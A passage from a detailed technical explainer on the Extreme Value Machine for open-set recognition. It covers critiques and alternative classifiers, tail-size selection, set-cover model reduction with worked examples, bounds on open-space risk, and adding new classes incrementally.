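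Their premise, that the known classes carry no information about where unknown ones will appear, is too strong as a general claim. If the known and unknown classes come from the same source, such as a catalogue of animal species, the spacing among the known classes gives a rough idea of how close the next one will be. But that spacing is little help in predicting how close a sensor fault or a type of object from outside the catalogue will be. Even within the catalogue, a class that looks isolated could have close relatives missing from the training set.

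### Two alternatives

Vignotto and Engelke propose two classifiers that do not use distances between known classes. Both pool all the known classes and test only whether a query belongs to the pool, so a separate classifier has to assign the class.

Their GPD classifier (GPDC) uses the distances from the query to its nearest training points. Let d₁, …, d_k be the k smallest distances and u the next one. The classifier computes

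$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{d_i}{u}$$

They prove that, as the training set grows, ξ̂ tends to −1/p if the query lies where known classes produce points, and to 0 if there is a gap around it. Suppose the four nearest points in two dimensions (p = 2) are at distances 0.20, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.40. With k = 3, p·ξ̂ is about −0.8, close to the −1 expected for a known sample. If the query moves away so that each distance increases by 5, the value becomes about −0.05, because the distances no longer shrink towards zero, even though their spacing is the same.

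A query can pass this test in a region where known samples are possible but very rare. The GPDC therefore also estimates the radius of a ball around the query that would contain 1/n of the known samples, where n is the size of the training set. It rejects the query if this radius is unusually large. To set the two cut-offs, the classifier treats each training point in turn as a query and chooses values that together reject at most a fraction α of them. By choosing α, the user directly controls how often the classifier rejects known samples, which Vignotto and Engelke found the EVM's δ does not allow.

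The other method, the GEV classifier (GEVC), is named after the generalized extreme value distribution, which combines the Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull families in one formula. It finds the distance from every training point to its nearest neighbour of any class and fits one Weibull distribution to all n distances. It rejects a query if, under this fit, less than a fraction α of known samples would have a nearest neighbour as far away as the query's. These distances really are minima, as the Fisher-Tippett theorem requires. They aren't fully independent, since two points can be each other's nearest neighbour, but Vignotto and Engelke judge the dependence weak enough to ignore.

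The GEVC amounts to drawing a ball of the same radius around every training point. It doesn't favor isolated classes, but it will tend to reject too many members of a sparse class and accept too much around a dense one. The suggested remedy is to train a separate classifier for each class and call a query unknown only if all of them reject it. Neither method has an equivalent of the EVM's reduction step, and Vignotto and Engelke leave storing only part of the training data to future work.

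### Results on toy data, letters and thyroid patients

To show the effect of the EVM's wider margins around isolated classes, Vignotto and Engelke drew 600 training points from three two-dimensional normal distributions. The 800 test points came from the same three classes and one unknown class. The unknown class was well separated from the known ones but closer to one of them than the known classes were to each other. The EVM had an AUROC of 0.853, against 0.997 for the GPDC and 0.999 for the GEVC. This means the EVM gave the unknown sample the higher score in about 15% of pairs of one known and one unknown sample. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold δ, so a better choice of δ couldn't have changed the result. Vignotto and Engelke used τ = 20 and report that other values gave similar results.

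This test shows that the failure can happen in an easy problem, but not how often it happens in practice, because the example was built to produce the failure.

On the Letter dataset the gap was much smaller. The test followed the protocol of Rudd and colleagues, with 20 random choices of known letters, and used τ = 75 for the EVM and k = 22 for the GPDC. The GPDC had the best F1 scores, and the GEVC was competitive with both the GPDC and the EVM. All three did better than a one-class SVM, even though the SVM's settings had been tuned using unknown samples. But Vignotto and Engelke set the thresholds of all four methods with the formula that depends on the number of unknown classes in the test, so the comparison didn't show whether the GPDC's control over false rejections is an advantage in practice.

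A simpler limitation is that the EVM can't learn from a single class, because no anchor then has a half-distance to fit. This ruled it out for a third dataset, with measurements from 6,666 healthy people and 250 people with thyroid disease, where the task was to detect the patients after training on healthy people alone. The GPDC had an AUROC of 0.931, the one-class SVM 0.912 and the GEVC 0.897. The figures for the GPDC and the SVM are somewhat inflated, since Vignotto and Engelke tried several settings for both methods and reported the best.

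None of these tests used deep features. They support the criticism about isolated classes in low dimensions, but they don't show that either alternative would beat the EVM on images.

### How others have received the critique

The critique appeared in 2018, and Vignotto and Engelke published a peer-reviewed version, *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection*, in 2020. Rudd and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. Koch and colleagues extended the EVM in 2022 and called it state of the art for open-set recognition, without citing the critique.

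In May 2026, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin reviewed the use of extreme value theory in machine learning in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. They briefly say that the earlier paper discussed shortcomings in how the EVM applies the theory, and then present the GPDC as an alternative. Their review doesn't independently confirm those shortcomings, because Engelke co-wrote both papers and the review reports no new comparison. Readers can check the mathematical objections themselves, though, and the two about the floor and the threshold hold up.

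The review also points out that the exponent p in these results is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data effectively vary. A network may produce 4,096 numbers per image while the images vary in far fewer independent ways. A user therefore can't predict the shape of a Weibull fit from the number of features.

### How large should the tail be?

Rudd and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the variation in the EVM's performance to the tail size τ, and they acknowledge that extreme value theory provides no principled way to choose it. The theory describes what happens as the sample grows and the tail becomes a vanishing fraction of it, but doesn't determine which fraction is small enough for a given dataset. A small tail gives noisy estimates, while a large one includes ordinary values that the theory doesn't cover.

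One diagnostic for this problem, used by *C2AE*, is the mean excess function, the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it. For a GPD tail, this average changes linearly with the threshold, so one can look for the point beyond which its plot is straight. The EVM has a separate tail for every training point, so inspecting plots is impractical. Rudd and colleagues instead chose τ by cross-class validation, which picks the value that classifies best, whether or not a Weibull distribution fits the tail.

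On Letter, Rudd and colleagues set the tail size τ to 75, or 0.5% of the 15,000 training points. For ImageNet, an automated search tried 50 combinations of settings on the first 50 classes, with τ between 100 and 32,000. Each trial held out a third of the data, so they multiplied the best τ by 1.5 to get 33,998. The first batch had 64,817 training points, so the "tail" contained more than half of them. Rudd and colleagues call this result surprising and counter-intuitive. The GPDC's theory, however, requires the tail's share of the data to shrink to zero as the dataset grows.

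The paper argues that a fraction of the data is probably the wrong measure, because a space with 4,096 dimensions has many more directions in which boundary points can lie than one with 16. It divides τ by the number of dimensions and the number of classes, and reports 0.17 for both datasets. The ImageNet figure is right, since 33,998/(4,096 × 50) is 0.17. For Letter, 75/(16 × 15) is 0.31 using the 15 known classes, and 75/(16 × 26) is 0.18 using all 26 letters. The two datasets therefore match only roughly, and only if one counts the 11 letters that served as unknowns in the open-set test.

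A closer match wouldn't prove much either, since it would rest on two datasets and a formula chosen after seeing the results. The formula also fails for a face-recognition experiment by Koch and colleagues, which had 128 features, 1,680 people and 2,900 training photographs. They set τ to 75, but at 0.17 points per dimension per class it would have to be about 36,600, more than twelve times the number of photographs.

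The way distances grow in high dimensions better explains why such different tail sizes can work. Where the power law holds, the distance to the τ-th nearest point is proportional to τ^(1/p). Making the tail a hundred times larger increases this distance tenfold in two dimensions, but by only 26% in twenty. If the data vary in many directions, a very large tail may widen the acceptance regions only modestly. This is a rough guide because the power law won't hold exactly across half a dataset, but it fits some of the later results.

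Koch and colleagues varied the tail size τ on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found almost no effect on accuracy. Günther and colleagues had reported the same for faces. Tail size mattered more for historical handwriting. The ICDAR17 dataset has five pages by each of 720 writers, and Koch and colleagues used 504 of the writers as known classes, with four training pages each. Tails of 5 or 10 identified more known writers correctly than larger tails when the system was allowed to accept 10% of pages by unknown writers. At limits of 1% and 0.5%, this advantage faded as they added more writers.

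They interpret this as a sign that the handwriting data need steep boundaries and little coverage of the space between classes. The features may also have contributed, because the CIFAR-100 network had been fine-tuned to separate that dataset's classes, while the handwriting network had been trained without writer labels. If fine-tuning had already moved the CIFAR-100 classes far apart, many different boundaries between them would give the same answers. The handwriting features had 6,400 dimensions, more than those of either dataset in the original paper, so the choice of τ can matter even when feature vectors are long.

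## How does set cover reduce the number of stored points?

Each anchor the EVM stores adds a distance to compute for every query. To discard redundant anchors, Rudd and colleagues solve a set-cover problem, which means choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element. Here the elements are the training points of one class, and each anchor's set contains the points it covers.

Let Ψ_i(x_j) be the inclusion probability that anchor i gives to training point j of the same class. Anchor i covers point j, and makes it redundant, if Ψ_i(x_j) ≥ ς. Anchor i therefore covers every member of its class within a distance of λ_i(−ln ς)^(1/κ_i), which is the acceptance radius formula with ς in place of δ. With ς = 0.5, the example anchor (κ = 7.7, λ = 1.43) covers class members up to 1.36 away.

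The EVM reduces each class separately. For a class of N points, let I_i be 1 if the model keeps point i and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \quad \text{so that for every } j \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } I_i = 1 \text{ and } \Psi_i(x_j) \ge \varsigma$$

A solution always exists, because every point covers itself with Ψ = 1 and one could simply keep them all.

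When each class's score comes from its single best anchor, removing anchors can only shrink the region that the model accepts. At a fixed δ, reduction never makes the EVM accept an unknown sample it would have rejected before, but it can make it reject more known ones. Training points are still accepted as long as ς is at least δ, because some remaining anchor gives each of them at least ς, but they can be misclassified. For example, a point that had Ψ = 1 as its own anchor may get only 0.5 from its class after reduction, while an anchor of another class gives it 0.8. If the EVM averages the k best anchors instead, training points may also be rejected, because set cover ensures only one high value per point.

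### Why the smallest cover is hard to find

Trying every subset of anchors is infeasible because a class of N points has 2^N subsets. The first ImageNet batch had about 1,300 training points per class, which gives each class roughly 10^390 subsets.

Nobody knows a much better method that works for every collection of sets. In 1972 the computer scientist Richard Karp showed that set cover belongs to a large group of problems for which a fast algorithm for any one would yield fast algorithms for all. Another problem in the group is to post guards at as few junctions as possible so that every road in a network has a guard at one end or both. This can easily be rewritten as a set cover problem in which the roads are the elements and each junction's set contains the roads that meet there. A fast algorithm for set cover would therefore give a fast way to solve the guard problem, and through it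 the rest of the group. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard, and most believe that no fast algorithm for them exists.

Rudd and colleagues point out that their minimisation is a special case of set cover, which is NP-hard. Special cases of hard problems can be easy, so this doesn't prove that the minimisation is hard. With a single feature, for example, each anchor covers an interval, and a sweep from left to right quickly finds the smallest cover. But covering points with balls centred on some of them is NP-hard even in a plane with balls of equal radius, so the geometry is unlikely to make an exact method practical.

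### The greedy algorithm

Rudd and colleagues use a greedy approximation. It repeatedly keeps the anchor that covers the most uncovered points, until the kept anchors cover every point.

Suppose that five points of a class are equally spaced on a line, in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Points 1 to 4 each cover themselves and their immediate neighbours. Point 5 is close to another class, so its radius is smaller and it covers only itself.

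| Point | Coverage set | Still to cover after keeping point 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | none |
| 2 | {1, 2} | none |
| 3 | {1, 3, 4} | {4} |
| 4 | {3, 4, 5} | {4, 5} |
| 5 | {5} | {5} |

Points 1, 3 and 4 tie at the start because each covers three points. If the algorithm breaks ties by taking the lowest number, it keeps point 1. Point 4 then covers both remaining points, so the algorithm keeps it and stops. Points 1 and 4 are a smallest possible cover because no single point covers all five.

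The tie-break affects how many points are kept here. If the algorithm had started with point 3, points 2 and 5 would have remained uncovered. No anchor covers both, so it would have kept three points instead of two.

There is a limit to how bad the result can get. Suppose the smallest possible cover has m points. At every stage, those m points together cover everything that is still uncovered, so at least one of them covers at least 1/m of it, and the greedy choice covers no less. After t choices, the number of uncovered points is at most

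$$N\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{t} < N e^{-t/m}$$

Once t reaches m·ln N, this number is below 1, which means every point is covered. Rounding t up to a whole number adds at most one choice, so the greedy cover has at most m(1 + ln N) points.

For a class of 1,300 points, the factor 1 + ln N is about 8.2, so in the worst case the EVM could store about eight times as many anchors as it needs. Rudd and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better bound. That result applies to arbitrary sets, but better guarantees exist for some geometric cases, such as discs in a plane.

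### Which points survive?

Coverage isn't symmetric, because each anchor has its own radius. In the five-point example, point 4 covers point 5 but not vice versa. Suppose another member of the example anchor's class lies 1.2 away from it, with the same κ but half the scale because other classes are closer to that member. The example anchor gives this point an inclusion probability of 0.77 and covers it at ς = 0.5, but the point gives the example anchor a probability of practically 0 and so doesn't cover it.

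The greedy algorithm tends to keep whichever of two neighbouring points is farther from other classes. Rudd and colleagues contrast extreme vectors, which they say carry information about inclusion over the entire class, with an SVM's support vectors, which mostly describe the boundary. The edge of a class can still have many extreme vectors because the balls there are small, so it takes more of them to cover the same number of points.

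The algorithm tends to select outliers last. A point lying among members of another class has a small radius and few members of its own class nearby, so it rarely covers anything but itself. The algorithm selects such a point only when no other choice covers more. Rudd and colleagues write that outliers enter the cover "very late, if at all", and present this as a natural result of minimising the number of points.

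Full set cover doesn't always remove outliers. It can drop an outlier only if another anchor of the same class covers it, and lying inside another class's ball doesn't count. A mislabelled point deep inside another class is the kind most worth removing, but it is also one of the least likely to be covered by an anchor from its own class.

The minimisation also ignores any members of other classes that an anchor covers. An anchor that covers 30 points of its own class counts the same whether its ball contains no points of other classes or five. Rudd and colleagues acknowledge that set cover has no parameter for this trade-off and suggest adding weights to the problem in future work.

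### Meeting a fixed budget

The threshold ς controls the number of extreme vectors only indirectly. So does the tail size, since each anchor covers more when τ is larger. A device with limited memory may need a definite maximum, so Rudd and colleagues also describe a bisection that searches for a suitable ς in each class:

1. Set ς to 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, and run the greedy algorithm.
2. If the cover has more points than the budget allows, move ς halfway towards the lower end of the remaining range, so that each anchor covers more. If it has fewer, move ς halfway towards the upper end.
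3. Stop when the cover matches the budget or when ς changes by less than a set tolerance. If the final cover is still too large, keep only the anchors that the greedy algorithm chose first, up to the budget.

Rudd and colleagues also mention a simpler option, which is to keep ς fixed and stop the greedy algorithm after a set number of choices. This avoids the repeated runs that make bisection slower. Stopping early leaves out the anchors that add the least coverage, which will often include outliers. It also leaves some training points without an anchor that covers them, so they are no longer protected from rejection.

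### The Letter compression test

To see how much this lowers accuracy, Rudd and colleagues reduced a model of the Letter dataset to several sizes. The last column of the table gives the distance within which the example anchor would cover other points at each ς, and isn't part of their results.

| ς | Training points kept | Accuracy | Coverage radius of the example anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 96% | 0 |
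| 0.492 | 50% | about the same | 1.37 |
| 0.186 | 40% | about the same | 1.53 |
| 0.008 | 10% | 92% | 1.75 |

Discarding 60% of the points barely changed the error rate. Keeping only 10% doubled it, from 4% to 8%, but left the model with fewer than 60 anchors per letter on average. Rudd and colleagues conclude that ς can vary widely with little effect on classification. This may be because an anchor's reach changes little with ς when the curve is steep. Lowering ς from 0.492 to 0.008 extends the example anchor's reach by only 28%. On ImageNet, they used only ς = 0.5, which kept 25% to 30% of the points.

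This was a closed-set test, in which every letter was a known class and the EVM had nothing to reject. In open-set use, the smallest model could reject some of its own training points. At ς = 0.008, a training point counts as covered even if its best remaining anchor gives it a probability of only 0.008, but the rejection threshold in the hardest open-set Letter test was about 0.07. The test also had no comparison with a random 10% of the points, so it doesn't show how much of the 92% accuracy is due to the greedy selection.

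### Clustering before fitting

Set cover discards anchors after the EVM has fitted a Weibull distribution to each one. The clustering-based EVM (C-EVM) instead shrinks the training set before any fitting. Henrydoss, who published it with four co-authors in 2020, describes its predictions as better and faster.

The C-EVM runs the clustering algorithm DBSCAN within each class. DBSCAN links points in dense regions into clusters of any shape. The C-EVM replaces each cluster with its centroid, the average of its members, and fits Weibull distributions only to the centroids (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023, *LORD*). The centroids serve both as anchors and as the points of other classes in the tails. A cluster of a hundred points therefore contributes one half-distance to a tail instead of a hundred, so a tail of the same size τ reaches farther out.

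Using centroids changes the boundary in ways that set cover doesn't. Set cover keeps real training points, but a centroid can lie where the class has no samples, such as the middle of a ring-shaped cluster. Koch and colleagues found in 2022 that outliers also have a large effect on the centroids, pulling them off centre, which makes the model quicker to adapt to new data but more exposed to bad samples.

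Clustering doesn't guarantee a smaller model either. If the data have few dense groups, most points stay as they are. On CIFAR-100, DBSCAN removed only about 3% of the points on average, and Koch and colleagues got almost identical results from the C-EVM and the ordinary EVM.

The opposite problem can occur when the training data are very dense. In *LORD*, Koch and colleagues mixed samples of different known classes to create artificial negatives for a toy dataset. Beyond a certain number, adding more negatives left fewer after clustering, because they merged into larger clusters. On CIFAR-100 and two sets of face photographs, the C-EVM again behaved much like the ordinary EVM. These tests give little reason to expect clustering to improve recognition on deep features, although it may still save computation where the data form dense groups.

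### Weighted maximum K-set cover

The threshold in ordinary set cover is all-or-nothing. With ς = 0.5, a point with an inclusion probability of 0.51 counts as fully covered, and one with 0.49 doesn't count at all. Koch and colleagues replaced the threshold with the probabilities themselves and fixed the number of anchors per class at no more than K, which removes the need for bisection. Their problem is to

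$$\text{maximise } \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} \left(\beta_{ij}\Psi_i(x_j) + \beta_{ji}\Psi_j(x_i)\right) \quad \text{so that } \sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i \le K \text{ and } \beta_{ij}+\beta_{ji} \le 1$$

The variable γ_i is 1 if the model keeps point i and 0 otherwise. The variable β_ij is 1 if the probability that anchor i includes point j counts, which requires the model to keep point i, and 0 otherwise. The last condition penalises mutual coverage by counting only one of the two probabilities between i and j when the model keeps both. Koch and colleagues argue that without this penalty, the selection would be biased towards points very close to the centre of the class, which tend to cover one another.

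They solve this greedily too:

1. For each point i, add up the inclusion probabilities Ψ_i(x_j) that it gives to the other points of its class.
2. Keep the point with the highest total.
3. From the total of every remaining point i, subtract the probability that i gives to the point just kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the class has K anchors.

In the five-point example, suppose the probability is 1 for every covered point and 0 for every other point. If we don't count a point as covering itself, the totals for points 1 to 5 are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 0. If the algorithm again breaks the tie by keeping point 1, the totals for points 2 and 3 fall to 0 and 1, because both cover point 1. Point 4 still has a total of 2, so for K = 2 the algorithm keeps points 1 and 4, as before.

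The two methods differ when a class has a dense core and a few distant members. Suppose each of ten core points gives the other nine a probability of about 1, while two distant points include only each other, also with a probability of about 1. With a budget of two, ordinary set cover keeps one point from each group. The weighted method first keeps a core point, because each core point has a total of 9 and each distant point has a total of 1. This lowers the totals of the other core points only to 8, so the second anchor also comes from the core, as do the next six.

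This happens because the penalty applies only to pairs of kept anchors. If two anchors both include a third point, the objective counts that point twice, whereas ordinary set cover counts it only once. Koch and colleagues say their method generalises ordinary set cover, which they recover by replacing the probabilities with zeros and ones. But the probabilities in this example are already close to zero or one and the two methods still choose differently, so the correspondence isn't exact.

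Koch and colleagues compared the methods on a toy dataset with three classes and ten anchors per class. Ordinary set cover produced scattered boundaries and was sensitive to outliers, since it has to use some of its ten anchors to cover them. The weighted method ignored the outliers, drew its boundaries around the dense centres of the classes and left more open space between them.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the distant points are. If they are mislabelled, removing them improves the model. If they are a rare but genuine form of the class, such as the few photographs of a person in profile, the weighted method can leave them with no nearby anchor, so the EVM will tend to reject similar queries or assign them to another class. Ordinary set cover with a fixed ς keeps an anchor that covers each of them. Koch and colleagues also tried clustering each class first and applying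 the weighted method to the centroids. This gave distant points more influence on the boundary than the weighted method alone, while still limiting each class to K anchors.

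## Is its open-space risk really bounded?

The EVM accepts only points in a finite region of feature space when it uses straight-line distance and a rejection threshold δ above 0, and raising δ shrinks that region. This bound isn't guaranteed for cosine distance, which Rudd and colleagues used on ImageNet, unless every feature vector has the same length.

Rudd and colleagues claim that the extreme vectors provide "an abating bound on open space risk". Open-space risk is a share of the accepted region, so it can't exceed 1, even for a classifier that accepts everything. The claim therefore has substance only if it means that the accepted region is finite and that a user can make it smaller.

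### Compact abating probability

The word "abating" comes from the compact abating probability (CAP), which Scheirer, Jain and Boult introduced in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* in 2014. In a CAP model, the probability of class membership falls as a point moves away from the known data into open space. A threshold on that probability can then confine the class to a compact region, roughly meaning one of limited extent.

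Earlier open-set classifiers lacked this property. The 1-vs-Set machine, which Scheirer and colleagues proposed in 2013, accepts the points between two parallel planes. This excludes much of what an ordinary linear classifier would accept, but the region between the planes is still unbounded, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out.

In their open-world paper, Bendale and Boult prove a theorem that extends the idea to non-negative sums of CAP models, and they note that it also holds for a maximum, which the EVM uses. They argue that each model accepts a compact region with no open space if its threshold is strict enough, and that a finite union of compact regions is compact. Their proof then uses the smallest of the individual thresholds. This is correct for distances, such as NNO's radius, but for probabilities it should be the largest, because a lower probability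 threshold accepts a larger region. The theorem still holds with this change.

They also warn that a reject option doesn't by itself limit open-space risk. A linear SVM that rejects points close to its dividing plane, for example, still accepts points arbitrarily far away.

*Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) states that the EVM can bound the region it labels as known because it creates CAP models. It gives no proof for the EVM, and its statement is hardly independent confirmation, since Boult also co-wrote the EVM paper.

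### A proof for the EVM

The main text of the EVM paper has no theorem on open-space risk, but the formula for the acceptance radius leads to a short proof. Anchor i accepts the queries within a distance of

$$R_i(\delta) = \lambda_i\,(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$$

If δ is between 0 and 1 and the fitted parameters are positive and finite, this radius is finite. The model has finitely many anchors, so the accepted region is a finite union of balls. In p dimensions, its volume is at most V_p·ΣR_i^p, where V_p is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

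As δ approaches 1, every radius shrinks towards 0. Suppose that open space begins at a distance r from the training points. A user can then remove all open-space risk by setting δ to at least

$$\delta_r = \max_i\, \exp\left(-(r/\lambda_i)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

At this threshold no ball has a radius above r, so every accepted point lies within r of a training point. For the running example's anchor (κ = 7.7, λ = 1.43), δ must be 0.94 for r = 1 and 0.9997 for r = 0.5, both far above the values Rudd and colleagues tried for ImageNet. The scales there are different, but a zero-risk threshold will often be too strict to use.

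The proof also works when the EVM averages the k highest inclusion probabilities in a class. If the average is at least δ, one of the averaged values must be too, so the query still lies inside one of the balls.

The EVM's open-space risk is not bounded when δ = 0, the setting for the Letter test without unknown letters, because the EVM then accepts every point in the space.

SVMs have a similar condition. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that an SVM with a Gaussian kernel accepts a bounded region if and only if its bias, the constant added to its score, is negative. Far from the training data, the kernel terms approach zero and only the bias remains, so an SVM with a positive bias accepts every point there. In the EVM, −δ has the same role. The EVM accepts a point if its inclusion probability minus δ is not negative, and far from every anchor this difference is close to −δ. SVM training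 can produce a bias of either sign, whereas the user of an EVM chooses δ.

This proof doesn't depend on extreme value theory. A Gaussian curve of fixed width around each training point would also give a finite region. The bound therefore holds even if the objections to the Weibull fit are correct, but it isn't evidence for the fit.

Fitting a Weibull isn't enough to bound open-space risk, as some other classifiers show. According to Mendes Júnior and colleagues, the W-SVM's region is bounded because of its one-class model, not because of extreme value theory. They add that the probability-of-inclusion SVM, a related method by Jain, Scheirer and Boult that fits Weibulls to SVM scores, can accept an unbounded region. This happens when the SVM's bias falls within the range of scores used for the fit, because points far from all the data then get scores like those of known samples.

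### Removing anchors and adding classes

If each class's score comes from its highest-scoring anchor, model reduction can only shrink the accepted region. The open-space risk can still go up because it is a ratio, and the reduction may remove a larger share of the accepted region near the training data than of the accepted region far from it.

Suppose a class has training points at 0 and 2.5 on a line, with acceptance radii of 3 and 1, and open space begins at a distance of 1 from any training point. Together the two anchors accept the interval from −3 to 3.5. Open space makes up 2.5 of its 6.5 units, so the risk is 2.5/6.5, or 0.38. The first anchor covers the second point, so set cover discards the second anchor. The accepted interval now ends at 3 and has a length of 6, but it still contains the same 2.5 units of open space, so the risk rises to 0.42 even though the model accepts strictly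 less.

A new class adds one ball for each of its anchors, so the region stays finite after any number of updates, provided that each update adds finitely many anchors with finite radii. But its total volume can grow without limit because the number of classes can. Each new class can also cover space where the model used to answer "unknown", including space where classes it still doesn't know will appear.

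### How large can a bounded region be?

For a given training set, the Weibull fit puts an upper limit on the radii. The scale λ can't exceed the largest half-distance in the tail, and if δ is at least 1/e (about 0.37), the acceptance radius can't exceed λ. In that case, no ball reaches farther from its anchor than half the distance between the two most widely separated training points.

At lower thresholds δ, the limit is (−ln δ)^(1/κ) times the largest half-distance. For δ = 0.05, this factor is 3.0 when κ = 1, 1.7 when κ = 2 and 1.15 when κ = 7.7.

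No single upper limit on the radii applies to all training sets, because the radii grow with the distances between classes. Isolated classes therefore get larger radii, which Vignotto and Engelke criticise. A designer could add a maximum radius to the EVM, but would have to choose its value.

In high dimensions, the risk ratio can be close to 1 even when the balls are only slightly too large. If a ball of radius 1.36 is centered on a training point with no others nearby, and open space begins at a distance of 1 from that point, the share of the ball in open space is 1 − (1/1.36)^p, where p is the number of dimensions. This is 46% in two dimensions, 99.3% in the 16 dimensions of the Letter data, and almost exactly 100% in 4,096 dimensions.

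More training points barely lower the ratio. Suppose a ball in 4,096 dimensions has a radius just 1% larger than the distance at which open space begins. Even if all 64,817 points from the first ImageNet batch lay inside it, the space near them would fill less than a trillionth of its volume. So with straight-line distance, the ratio is zero when every ball is small enough and jumps to nearly 1 when the balls are slightly larger. Real features vary in far fewer independent directions, and a ratio computed over those directions alone would change more gradually, but the definition integrates over the whole space.

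A finite region can also be in the wrong place. In Vignotto and Engelke's toy example, the region was finite at every positive threshold, but the EVM did much worse than their alternatives. They attribute such failures to differences in geometry between the known and unknown classes. Neither the region's volume nor the risk ratio measures how many unknown samples fall inside the region and are therefore accepted.

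### Cosine distance turns the balls into cones

The proof above assumes that a point far from the training data is also far from every anchor under the EVM's distance measure. Cosine distance breaks this assumption because it depends only on the angle between two vectors. If a query's feature vector becomes a million times longer, its cosine distance to every anchor and its inclusion probability stay the same.

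Each anchor therefore accepts a cone that starts at the origin and never ends. With an acceptance radius of 0.2, for example, it accepts every vector within about 37 degrees of its direction, since the cosine of 37 degrees is about 0.8. As the big ball S_o in the definition of open-space risk grows, a larger share of the cone inside it lies far from the training points, and the risk approaches 1.

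Boult, one of the EVM's creators, had already described this problem with Bendale in the supplement to *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), the paper that introduced OpenMax. They wrote that cosine distance lacks the compact abating property, so it may fail to restrict open space for points that are close in angle but far apart in straight-line distance. They preferred a weighted combination of straight-line and cosine distance, which gives a finite region because the straight-line part alone eventually exceeds any limit. In their OpenMax tests, the combination did marginally better than either distance alone.

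Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine distance on ImageNet because straight-line distance gave poor results, and they don't discuss what the change means for their bound.

The usual fix is to divide every feature vector by its length, which places all the vectors on a sphere of radius 1 and turns the cones into caps. But the sphere is finite, so even a classifier that accepts everything has a bounded region there. A higher δ still matters because it makes the caps smaller. In three dimensions, a cap with a cosine radius of 0.2 covers 10% of the sphere.

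Normalising the vectors doesn't change any of the EVM's decisions, because it leaves all the angles as they were. It changes only the space in which we describe the accepted region. With or without normalisation, cosine distance ignores the vectors' length, which can be informative. Bendale and Boult observe that some images of unknown classes produce activations close to those of a known class but at a low overall level. A rule based on angles alone can't use that low level to reject them.

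### Which inputs does the network map into the region?

The bound applies to feature vectors, but users want to know which images the system will accept. Bendale and Boult argue in the OpenMax paper that open-space risk should be measured in feature space, not pixel space, and their theorem covers only feature space. This is reasonable because pixel distances are a poor guide to what a picture shows. But a bound in feature space does not establish that the network gives unfamiliar images unfamiliar features.

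A single network unit can map an unbounded set of inputs to a bounded set of features. Suppose the unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, and an anchor sits at 0 with an acceptance radius of 1.36. The accepted features then run from 0 to 1.36, but the accepted inputs include every number below 1.36, with no lower limit. Pixel values have limits, so the accepted inputs can't be unbounded for images, but a small region of features can still correspond to a large and varied set of pictures.

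Bendale and Boult proved in their open-world paper that limiting the risk in a linearly transformed space also limits it in the original space, but the theorem doesn't apply to deep networks because they aren't linear. The guarantee is also weak for linear transformations that discard dimensions. A ball in the reduced space corresponds to an endless cylinder in the original one, and its volume is finite in the proof only because Bendale and Boult ignore everything outside S_o. They acknowledge that a small risk in the reduced space may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

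How well the features separate unfamiliar images depends on the kind of image. The OpenMax paper discusses fooling images, which people can't recognise but a network assigns to a class with near certainty. Many have activations far from the average for that class, so a distance rule can reject them. Adversarial images, which someone has altered almost invisibly to change the network's answer, are harder to reject. OpenMax rejects a hammerhead shark image that the network labels as a scuba diver, but Bendale and Boult expect it to fail to reject a hammerhead altered so that the network labels it as a great white shark, because the two shark classes have similar activations. For the same reason, they expect it to accept many unknown classes that are close variants of known ones.

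OpenMax represents each class by a single average, whereas the EVM stores many anchors and may draw tighter boundaries between similar sharks if the network separates their features.

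## Can new classes be added without retraining?

The EVM can learn a new class without retraining the network that supplies its features or going back to the original training data. But the updated model usually differs from one trained on all the data at once, because set cover has already discarded many of the old points.

The alternative is to retrain the whole system whenever a new class appears. Bendale and Boult argued in 2014 that this doesn't scale, since training a network on 1,000 image classes took five or six days at the time.

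### The original update

When a batch of newly labelled samples arrives, Rudd and colleagues fit a Weibull distribution around each new point. The tail for each fit comes from points of other classes, both in the batch and among the model's existing extreme vectors. They then rerun set cover for each class over its old extreme vectors and new points. A new point does not always become an extreme vector, but it can replace an old one of the same class. In their ImageNet experiment, they reran set cover only for classes that had received new data.

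"The Extreme Value Machine" recommends adding points in batches instead of one at a time, because a batch is a richer sample of the new data and gives more meaningful Weibull fits.

### What happens to old anchors when a new class lands nearby?

A new class can require changes to an old one even if the old class receives no new samples. Koch and colleagues call this implicit concept drift and give the example of leopards and jaguars, which may occupy the same part of feature space.

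In their published update rule, Rudd and colleagues mention fitting models only for the new points, but they add that new classes can affect previously learned models. Anyone implementing the EVM therefore has to decide whether to refit the old anchors, and either choice has a drawback.

Suppose the running example's anchor (κ = 7.7, λ = 1.43) is an old extreme vector, and a new class arrives with points at distances 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 from it. If the EVM does not refit the old anchor, the anchor's acceptance radius at δ = 0.5 stays at 1.36, and it gives the nearest new point an inclusion probability of 0.77. That point still gets a probability of 1 from its own anchor. But halfway between the two anchors, the old anchor gives a probability of 0.999, so the EVM will usually assign queries there to the old class.

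The five nearest points of other classes now lie at distances of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 from the anchor. Refitting the anchor's model with τ = 5 gives κ ≈ 4.4 and λ ≈ 0.95. The acceptance radius falls to 0.87, and the nearest new point's inclusion probability falls from 0.77 to 0.06.

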